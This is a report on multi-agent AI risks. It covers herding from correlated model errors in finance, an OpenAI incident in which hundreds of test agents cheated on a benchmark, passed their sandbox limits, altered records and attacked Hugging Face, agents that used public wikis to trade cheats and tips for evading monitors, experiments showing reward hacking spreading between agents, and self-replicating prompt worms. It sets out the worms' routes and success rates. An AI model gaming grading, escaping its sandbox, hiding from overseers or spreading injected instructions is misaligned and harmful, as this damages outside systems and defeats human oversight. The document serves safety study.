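Something close to this happened in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by the staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Prices had been falling all day and buyers were getting scarce. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual-fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

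High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They soon began to sell, largely to one another, and the same contracts changed hands again and again. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. In one 14-second stretch, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Few buyers wanted to keep the contracts, although the high volume suggested demand.

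At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange CME stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. CME's Duffy (2010) told the Senate banking committee that the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts. Trading reopened at 1,056.75, and the price rose to 1,097 within three minutes.

Individual shares took longer to recover. Many firms' programs had rules to stop trading when prices moved abruptly, so that people could check the data. This is sensible for one firm, but that afternoon so many programs stopped together that some shares had almost no buyers left, and orders went through at prices as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. The regulators counted over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, at prices more than 60% away from those of minutes earlier. By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal.

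### Different models, same mistakes

The ten funds are safe only while their rules differ. If they all used the same AI model to make decisions, they would probably react to the same dip in the same way. The obvious remedy for this monoculture is for firms to use different models, but models from different companies are more alike than one might hope.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed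 more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would pick the same ones too. Better models also make fewer mistakes, so there are fewer to share. But a bank that buys a second model to check its first cannot treat the two as independent, and if it buys the best available models, the mistakes that remain may overlap more.

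The researchers also simulated how shared judgment affects a job market. Each firm ranked the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so part of the gap may reflect good judgment. Still, if the firms were deciding whether to sell a bond, the same agreement would lead many of them to sell at once.

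Shared software can also cause many firms to fail at once. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gives the example of a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike. Breeden urges authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at many firms as more likely than they have before.

It is less clear that language models would herd when they trade. In the experimental markets of *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), they priced an asset close to its fundamental value and showed little tendency to form bubbles, unlike human traders. Their strategies also varied less than people's. Such similarity should make markets calmer in ordinary times, but it would be dangerous if the models shared a wrong estimate of an asset's value, because few traders would bet against it. A model that usually relies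 on its own information may also follow the crowd if its operator tells it to maximise profit, since doing so is sometimes profitable.

### What financial authorities expect

Financial authorities consider herding by AI agents a plausible danger, though mostly a future one. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, warned that reliance on a few cloud, hardware and model providers, and on shared models and data, could amplify herding in a downturn, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. It also strongly encouraged company boards to consider safeguards, Reuters reported in *Global watchdog calls for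 tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

An AI system that monitors others can miss errors it shares with them. When Kim, Garg and colleagues had one model grade others, it marked wrong answers as correct if it would have given the same answers, and so it overrated weaker models.

By November the Bank of England was more worried. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics", and that common technologies and providers are tying the financial system more closely together. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) says that agents could also speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if every agent did what its owner wanted. For example, if a million agents moved their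 owners' savings out of a troubled bank, they could cause a bank run within minutes.

Agents trading with one another may also collude. Adrian (2026), an International Monetary Fund official, warns of this in the speech *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* and says that regulators could find collusion hard to detect because strategies would change quickly and be difficult to interpret. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, voiced similar concerns in November and added that trading agents could threaten liquidity, the ease with which investors can buy and sell (reported in Jakubowski (2026), *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

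For now, few financial firms give agents much freedom. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of respondents used agents to support decisions that people controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions. Only 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy, Business Quarter reports. These figures don't measure how much money the agents control, so one very large firm among the 2% could matter more than the rest. But Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Neither she nor Adrian named any market disruption that AI agents had caused.

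### Would a trading halt be enough?

Many exchanges already have circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large price move, and kill switches, which cut off a malfunctioning program. Adrian says that these tools have helped contain stress in heavily traded markets, and that models have driven much of the trading there for years. The five-second pause in 2010 is good evidence for this view, because it was enough to turn the price of the E-mini around.

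The pause that afternoon was also limited, since it covered one futures contract while thousands of shares went on trading. Adrian worries that fast automated trading will spread to private markets and to markets where buyers and sellers deal directly with each other, which may lack such safeguards or be too fragmented for them to work well. A trading halt would not stop a bank run either.

Monoculture could weaken halts even on an exchange. A pause works because it gives buyers time to notice that the price is too low. If most potential buyers use models that make the same mistake, they may keep selling after the pause. Breeden raises the possibility of a market-wide kill switch in case faulty models cause a meltdown. That would stop the losses from growing, but investors who needed cash would have to wait.

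Human checks have a different weakness, which is that they are slow. Breeden thinks it is "unlikely to be realistic" for a person to approve every action an agent takes. People restored AWS, partly by switching off automation that was making things worse, but they took 50 minutes to find the original fault and more than another hour and a half to repair it. The E-mini's price fell and started rising again in far less time. Human judgment is therefore more useful for setting limits in advance and for recovery than for stopping a crash in progress.

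Regulators are trying to find out how agents would behave before firms give them more control. *Project Logos* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, announced a simulated market in which central banks can watch language models manage portfolios. Breeden hopes this work will show which features of an agent's design lead to herding, and whether building public aims, such as stability, into agents' objectives would help. Members of the British parliament had accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, a charge it rejected in April, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). A simulation can show that a particular design herds under particular conditions, but it will be harder to show that real agents won't herd, because their makers keep changing the models and firms choose their own instructions.

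## Do agents lead one another into misconduct?

Unlike the trading programs of 2010, which obeyed their instructions, AI agents sometimes break instructions they have read, and they do it more often when they can see other agents doing the same. Most of the misconduct researchers have documented is reward hacking, or scoring well on a task by gaming the grading instead of doing the work. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents went further and attacked another company while trying to cheat on a test. Experiments published in November showed that a model that seldom cheats alone may cheat nearly every time once it has seen a teammate get away with it.

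### Notes in a package store

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, closed-off environments that limit what a program or agent can reach. It intended the agents in this case to work separately, but many of them installed software from the same internal package store, a server that holds ready-made program components. OpenAI had given them a shared login for the store, which made it a channel through which they could communicate.

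The first known request for help dates from 12 May 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. An agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note in the store asking for it. A day later, other agents had begun to find such notes and add their own. The shared login let them write to the store, so they did not have to hack anything.

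People at OpenAI saw parts of the activity. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a test whose agents were exchanging messages through the store, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In early July, the agents' traffic brought the store down. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders in charge of incidents did not yet understand how important the messages were.

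The tests came from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a given weakness in a program into a working attack. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the following days from the agents' messages and logs. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that late on 8 July one agent concluded that its task was impossible and used the new store to ask for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

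Most of the traffic was about cheating. Each task asked for a secret string as proof of a successful break-in, and within hours the agents had found a way to produce the string without breaking in. They didn't submit it because they expected a grader to read their logs and disqualify them. OpenAI had set up no such check, so they would have passed if they had submitted the string. Some agents had inferred from ExploitGym's published paper that there would be a check, and others got the idea from notes on the board. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to fool a grader that did not exist, so this was also partly an error cascade.

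Their search for information about the grader led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face logins that users had left exposed online, and posted them to the board. The next morning the same agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 agents joined the attack. The agents got past their sandbox limits and altered some of their own records. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on the 13th. A week later OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents. It calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

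### What the message board added

Some of the misconduct did not depend on contact between agents. On 13 May, a single agent had already used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face login to look for a missing file. If OpenAI had cut every link between the agents, many would still have tried to cheat, but they would have struggled to mount an attack on this scale.

The agents used the board to divide the work. The agent that founded the board gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which became a coordinator. The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents also developed conventions for claiming a job, pausing shared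 work and vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

Each agent's discoveries also became available to the others. After one agent found the weakness in Hugging Face's servers, a second reproduced the attack and posted its method. The share of the board's agents taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%. An agent working alone would have had to find the logins, the weakness and every later step itself. According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one worker to having administrative control in several of Hugging Face's server clusters.

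Most unusually, agents took risks that could benefit only others. An agent normally stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't use anything it learns from being graded. Through the board, it could arrange for the others to receive that information. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that might make them fail their own tasks. One agent with plenty of budget left hesitated because an experiment would forfeit its chance of passing. The others urged it on, and it wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In an earlier case, a volunteer went silent after a dangerous test, and within about ten minutes the other agents were telling one another not to repeat it.

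Despite all this activity, the agents never found a general way to fool the grader during the period that Wijk and colleagues studied. The investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Some of it was plainly bad. For instance, one agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and treated their silence as consent.

### Why over 90% joined the attack

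Before the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Peer pressure may have contributed, but there is no comparison group of agents that came across the logins on their own, so nobody knows how many would have attacked Hugging Face anyway. Many of the 533 had found the board while looking for ways to cheat, so they were probably more willing than average to take part.

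Wijk and colleagues had an AI model use the agents' written reasoning to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, although they had no time to check the labels closely. The model labelled 97 as seeking access to the grader or information about it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 referred to an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 to helping their peers. Most therefore seem to have expected some benefit for their own task.

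But the other agents' behaviour also made it easier for an agent to ignore a rule. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the scope of its task, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Few agents let their doubts stop them. One judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen logins. In a search of about 1,300 logs, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some thought reporting was not their job or saw no easy way to do it, and some took their concerns to the board instead.

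The board occasionally held agents back. One agent had gained unauthorized access to an email account and considered using it to write to the owner of a private dataset. It asked the board for consent, and another agent vetoed the message as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). That one objection was enough for the first agent to drop the plan, even though the agents were otherwise hacking.

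Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, worries that when agents build their own communication systems, they may more easily develop misaligned goals of their own. The incident only partly supports this. The agents mostly kept the goal their training had given them, which was to pass, but some extended it to helping other agents pass. An agent that gives up its own score so that strangers can pass is no longer simply maximising its reward, and a safety test designed only to detect selfish cheating could miss this behaviour.

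### Impossible tasks, long runs and rewarded teamwork

In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Relative to their number, the unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the rest, since (93/198) ÷ (7/700) ≈ 47. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of all the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, though some of the unsolved ones may just be very hard. An agent with an impossible task can only give up or look for another way to pass, and these agents rarely gave up.

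About 95% of the agents in the incident ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The other 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Some agents had budgets far larger than any customer gets. OpenAI found that the longer a model could reason, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and end up on the board. This cause is hard to separate from the first one, because an agent with a solvable task usually finishes early and so has less time to find the board.

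OpenAI had also trained the model to collaborate. In some training tasks, an agent could start a few helper agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. OpenAI believes that the model learned from these tasks that working with other agents helps, and then did so even where the tool was switched off. A review of one earlier training run supports this. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same during training, but more serious kinds, such as passing on data that other agents were not supposed to have, became much more common. A firmer test would be to train a similar model without the collaboration tasks and see whether it still communicated without authorisation.

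Training rewarded cheating directly, too. OpenAI asked one agent to rebuild a software library that it could not see. The agent found a way to read the hidden original, copied it and was rewarded. Another task required setting the time of a social media post, but the interface offered no way to do so. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time itself, and OpenAI rewarded that as well. Each such reward makes a model more likely to look for an unintended route the next time it gets stuck.

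OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Each cause is plausible, but "rare" is doubtful, because several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. Agents from other companies have done the same.

### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The agreed period for the investigation was 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the logs they read were from 7 July or later. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, which did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how the agents went on to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the investigators say it withheld nothing important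 to their conclusions, except where they note it.

Wijk and colleagues could not read the evidence themselves, because many of the 1,300 or so logs ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose log they were reading, and they made mistakes that the investigators sometimes caught only much later. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying to them, but they doubt that they would have noticed.

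Critics have focused on the terms of the review, and *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several of them. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, compared the review to a plane crash inquiry in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators get only days to read thousands of pages. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, objected to its limited scope. David Krueger of the University of Montreal argued that groups like METR need OpenAI's goodwill to keep their access, so they have to consider how hard they can press the company.

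The investigators' own report lends some support to Krueger. They write that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. In their defence, they twice asked for more data and OpenAI provided it. They estimate that their final set of logs covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, so the basic counts are probably close to the truth. The narrow scope is a bigger problem for the account of causes, which comes largely from OpenAI.

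### The German wiki

Other OpenAI agents had meanwhile been using DseWiki, a German programming wiki that anyone could edit, as a message board. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Four researchers, led by a group called the Nightingale Collective, published the case on 4 September 2026. OpenAI had allowed these agents to use the web but not to write on public sites. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes their assignment as some kind of web research benchmark. The agents traded answers, as well as tips on cheating and avoiding human monitors.

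The published figures for this case differ, mostly because they measure different things. Nolan reports more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, SiliconANGLE reports roughly 17,000 posts, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages. According to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, the highest figure covers a handful of wikis, so DseWiki alone probably received about 17,000 posts, which is consistent with Nolan's figure.

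The accounts of how long it lasted can be reconciled in the same way. tbreak reports that the agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May, succeeded on 24 May, and became much less active after 21 June. Willison dates a last flurry of edits to 1 and 2 July. Ars Technica's six weeks match the time from the first attempt to the end of the main activity, while Nolan's "roughly two months" fits better if the July edits are included. The agents used 3,700 different names, but one agent could use several, so this is not a count of agents.

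Reuters reported at least ten more sites besides the wiki, including a chemistry wiki a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008, and Fortune (2026) put the number at twelve. Volunteers were still finding others in mid-September, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The researchers think these agents belonged to a different group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. If so, two sets of OpenAI agents built message boards within a few months, which weakens the case that this was a rare accident. The wiki agents were also under time pressure, which may have been reason enough to share answers even when a task was possible.

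OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. OpenAI has since promised rules for disclosing such incidents, but unless companies are required to report them, there is no good way to estimate how often agents do this.

### One accepted cheat

Neither case can show that agents cheat because others do, since agents that were already inclined to cheat went looking for help. Vaid (2026) solved this problem by controlling what each agent saw in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*.

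Vaid, of Harvard Business School, gave agents programming problems with a set of tests they could run. One test contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade the agents to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent could therefore pass every test only by breaking the rules, for example by making its program return the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

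Agents in teams could also open a record that marked each of their teammates' programs as accepted or rejected. In many of the experiments, Vaid planted the record so that two groups of agents saw the same thing except for one detail. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. About four fifths of the agents ran gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, whose results are in the table.

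| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| The problem and a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| An empty team record, without that sentence | 6% |
| One accepted cheat | 96% |
| Three accepted cheats | 100% |
| An accepted cheat and a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
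| An unlabelled cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

Teammates had little influence on the first cheating in a team. In Vaid's experiment, 33% of agents placed in teams with an empty record cheated in the first round, far more than when they worked alone. But the team instructions included the sentence about accepted code, which had the same effect on agents working alone. Without that sentence, team members cheated about as rarely as lone agents. A system's designer can therefore cause agents to cheat just by describing how the grading works.

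Seeing a cheat had a large effect, though its size depended on the model. When shown one accepted cheat, gpt-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, up from 9%. The rate rose from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra and from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This result does not extend to all of Anthropic's models. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

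### Permission or a recipe

An agent that sees a cheat accepted learns that the system lets cheats through and how to write one. Vaid's experiments suggest that both lessons matter.

The main evidence that agents treat acceptance as permission comes from the labels. Agents copied the same code far more often when it was labelled as accepted than when it was labelled as rejected, left unlabelled or reported as later reversed. Many also cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, although such reasoning can omit the real reasons for a model's behaviour. Vaid looked for signs of permission inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, using a probe that detects whether the model has been told it may cheat. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating is allowed), an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabelled one 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this result adds little to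 the evidence.

Agents may have used a teammate's cheat as a recipe, since many copied cheats that the system had clearly rejected. Every honest program failed the faulty test, and a teammate's cheat was the only working example an agent had seen. Even a snippet of cheating code with no author raised the cheating rate among lone agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

Agents learn from an earlier cheat how to cheat, as well as whether cheating is allowed, so a rejected cheat can still spread if it stays in the record. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Vaid did not test the effect of deleting the rejected code.

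### How far cheating spreads, and how long it lasts

Vaid tested whether cheating spreads through a large group by building networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code that failed the faulty test. The record had no labels. Of the other agents, 11% cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

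Eleven per cent of the 191 unplanted agents in a network is about 21 agents, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so part of the growth must have another source. A separate experiment points to a likely cause. When agents saw six honest teammates fail, 14% of them cheated, although they had seen no cheating. None cheated when the record was empty. Honest work that keeps failing can therefore also push agents towards cheating, which may help explain why impossible tasks did so much harm at OpenAI.

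An accepted cheat influenced agents mainly while it stayed in their context, because the models' weights never changed. Agents that had seen one and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem came with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem followed the rule. It would be more worrying if a company trained its next model on such records, as OpenAI did in effect when it rewarded cheating during training.

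Early warnings in the team chat greatly reduced cheating. In teams that saw a single unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two warnings. A warning had much less effect once the system had accepted the cheat. Warning agents outside the chat also had little effect. When an honest agent left a note about the fault in the record, above its own code, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 of 84 without the note. Vaid relates this to a case study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which agents reported a cheat to their group but could not stop it.

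Every task in these experiments was a programming problem that no honest agent could pass, and in most of the experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat. AI models used a fixed definition to decide which programs counted as cheating. The results show that exposure can cause cheating, but not how common this is in ordinary work, where most tasks have an honest solution.

### Would a commercial product behave this way?

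The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's commercial products. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. The agents also lacked the products' standing instructions and "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. When OpenAI later retested the models on ExploitGym with the standing instructions and software of a commercial product, their tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each log OpenAI tried it on.

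This is a serious objection to treating the incident as a forecast for ordinary products. But the figures come from preliminary tests that OpenAI designed after it knew what had gone wrong, and its account of them does not mention other agents. Vaid's results show that a model can behave well alone and badly among other agents. Suppose the safeguards had cut the number of attackers from 700 to 7. Those 7 could still have posted logins and instructions for thousands of others. The attack would have stayed small if the safeguards also made each of the others 100 times less likely to join, but it might have grown large if they mainly stopped agents from starting an attack.

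Vaid's agents ran on released models, and their instructions explicitly prohibited the cheat. They did not have the full set of commercial safeguards either, but the experiment with the AI reviewer comes close to testing one of them, auto-review. The reviewer caught nearly every cheat, but a third of the agents that saw the rejected code still cheated. Auto-review may do better because it can block an action before it happens, whereas Vaid's reviewer judged finished work that other agents could still see after it was rejected.

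A product's safeguards do not protect outsiders during its development. To find out what its models can do, a developer has to switch some protections off, and it often runs thousands of copies at once. Hugging Face was not taking part in OpenAI's test, and the owners of the wikis had never agreed to host one.

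## Can an instruction spread from agent to agent like a virus?

OpenAI's agents shared logins and attack methods because most of them expected to gain from the attack. A self-replicating prompt can also spread among agents that gain nothing, because it contains an instruction to copy it. Researchers have built several such prompts since 2024. In the largest test on software that people actually use, *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) infected a second agent in 63% of trials. All of these tests ran in simulations or on private networks, and nobody has confirmed an outbreak outside them.

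A self-replicating prompt is only text and relies on the model of each agent it reaches. An AI-driven worm, such as the one in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), is a program that runs its own model and breaks into computers.

### Read, obeyed, stored, passed on

Text can spread in this way because a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data, which is also why any prompt injection works. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* compares this with the weakness that let the Morris worm spread across the internet in 1988, which was also an overlap between data and control. OpenAI trains its models to separate trusted instructions from untrusted ones, but still calls resistance to such attacks "a hard, open problem".

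Suppose Ben's agent reads an outsider's email and obeys an instruction in it. The agent may also save the instruction somewhere it will read again, such as a mail archive, a notes file or its own settings. It then copies the instruction into something other agents read, such as a reply to Ana. When Ana's agent opens the reply, the cycle starts again, but the instruction now comes from a colleague instead of a stranger.

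An instruction can spread without being stored, because an agent can read, obey and forward it within a single task. But a stored instruction has many more chances to spread, and it survives when the agent restarts.

The cycle works only if all four steps succeed, so their probabilities multiply. If each step works 80% of the time, the whole cycle works 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. With three contacts per agent, the reproduction number R is 3 × 0.41 = 1.23, and the instruction spreads. If any one step works only 60% of the time, R drops to 0.92 and the outbreak dies out. Defenders can therefore stop an outbreak without completely blocking any step, though an attacker can compensate by reaching more contacts.

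### Three demonstrations from 2024

Cohen and colleagues built the first worm of this kind, Morris II, and named it after the 1988 worm. They worked at Cornell Tech, the Technion in Israel and the software company Intuit, and tested the worm on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the open model LLaVA, according to Elgan in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*. They targeted experimental email assistants that saved incoming mail and looked up relevant old messages when writing a reply. A poisoned message could sit in the archive until a search retrieved it. The assistant then copied the message's instruction into its reply, along with private details from its owner's other mail, without the owner having to click on anything.

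*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises an updated version of the experiment, which used 2,000 real emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five of the assistants' emails compromised a new assistant. At that rate, R would exceed 1 only if an infected assistant sent more than five emails before someone cleaned it up, even if every recipient had the same kind of assistant. In another test, the instruction travelled through 20 hops. Copying and theft together succeeded nearly every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

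In Agent Smith, Gu and colleagues spread an attack through an image instead of a sentence. They simulated up to a million agents that all ran LLaVA-1.5, a small model that can read pictures. In each round, the simulation paired the agents at random, and one agent in each pair showed the other a picture from its memory. The researchers had altered one picture so that agents that stored it would tend to choose it again and would also produce harmful output. They gave it to a single agent, and about 30 rounds later nearly every agent had it. The simulation was an extreme monoculture, since every agent used the same model and the researchers had tuned the picture to that model. They also calculated that such an outbreak dies out when the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round is at least half the chance that a contact passes the picture on. It is half because only one agent in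 each pair shows a picture.

The third demonstration, Prompt Infection, spread through messages between cooperating agents. According to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), Lee and Tiwari turned a weakness in one place into a failure of the whole system. A poisoned document needs to reach only one agent in a team. The agents then pass its instruction along until it reaches one with the tool the attack needs, such as a tool for sending data out. The teams were vulnerable even when their members could not see all of one another's messages.

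The models in these experiments are now old, and the researchers set up the test environments themselves. Later work has used more realistic targets and agents that can do more. OpenClaw agents, for example, can run commands, install add-ons and edit their own settings. In addition to AgentWorm, *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports an attack that spreads between different agent programs through the files they store.

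### AgentWorm

Each OpenClaw agent has a file of operating rules that the software loads into its context whenever the agent starts. The model treats these rules as authoritative, but the agent can also edit them. AgentWorm gets an agent to add the attacker's text to this file, and from then on the agent follows that text as if its owner had written it.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, ran several unmodified copies of OpenClaw on one machine in a private network, connected by a relay that imitated a group chat. They infected the first agent and then left the agents alone. The attack could reach the second agent through a link to a web page, a recommended add-on package (a "skill"), or a direct message containing the attack text. It carried one of three commands, which collected information about the computer, wasted its processing power, or fetched further orders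 from the internet. They tested five models, with 50 trials for each combination of model, route and command, for a total of 2,250 trials.

A trial counted as a success only if the second agent saved the text in its rules, carried out the command after a restart, and then sent the text on while doing an ordinary task.

| Model | Web page | Add-on package | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
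| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| Average | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Most attacks through web pages and direct messages failed against GLM-5 and Nemotron, but nearly nine in ten of those delivered in packages succeeded. Installing a package normally involves following set-up instructions, so an order to change the agent's rules looks less strange there. The 82% was measured with packages that the researchers had already put on the test machines, but a real attacker would first have to get one past the automated malware scan at OpenClaw's public registry.

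Retries also made the attack more successful. An infected agent could make up to three attempts on its target, each lasting up to eight turns of conversation. The average success rate was 46% on the first attempt and rose to 63% with retries. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 54% to 78%, but GLM-5's rose only from 48% to 56%.

The command the worm carried affected how often the more resistant models complied, although the paper concludes that it made no difference. That conclusion is roughly true of Minimax-M2.5 on two of the three routes. When the text came by direct message, GLM-5 complied in 62% of trials if the command was to collect information, but in only 16% if it was to fetch further orders. Some models' compliance evidently depends on what an instruction would make them do, and developers could try to strengthen that tendency.

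In 90 further trials, no agent removed the text from its rules during five restarts, and the agents carried out the command after most restarts.

### Spread over several hops

Zhang and colleagues tested how far the worm could travel by starting 90 chains of agents and following each for up to five hops. The worm went furthest through add-on packages, averaging 4.8 hops, compared with 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages.

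The direct messages did worst because each model reworded them before passing them on. A web page or a package is a fixed file, so the fifth agent receives exactly what the first one did. As the direct messages spread, an order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a peer, and the details of what to change became vaguer. Infected agents were supposed to compare the new copy with the original word by word, but this did not fully prevent the decay. An average hop by direct message succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 96% for packages.

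Rewording therefore slows the spread of an instruction, but only when the models have to write it out themselves. A filter that searches for one exact text will also miss the reworded copies.
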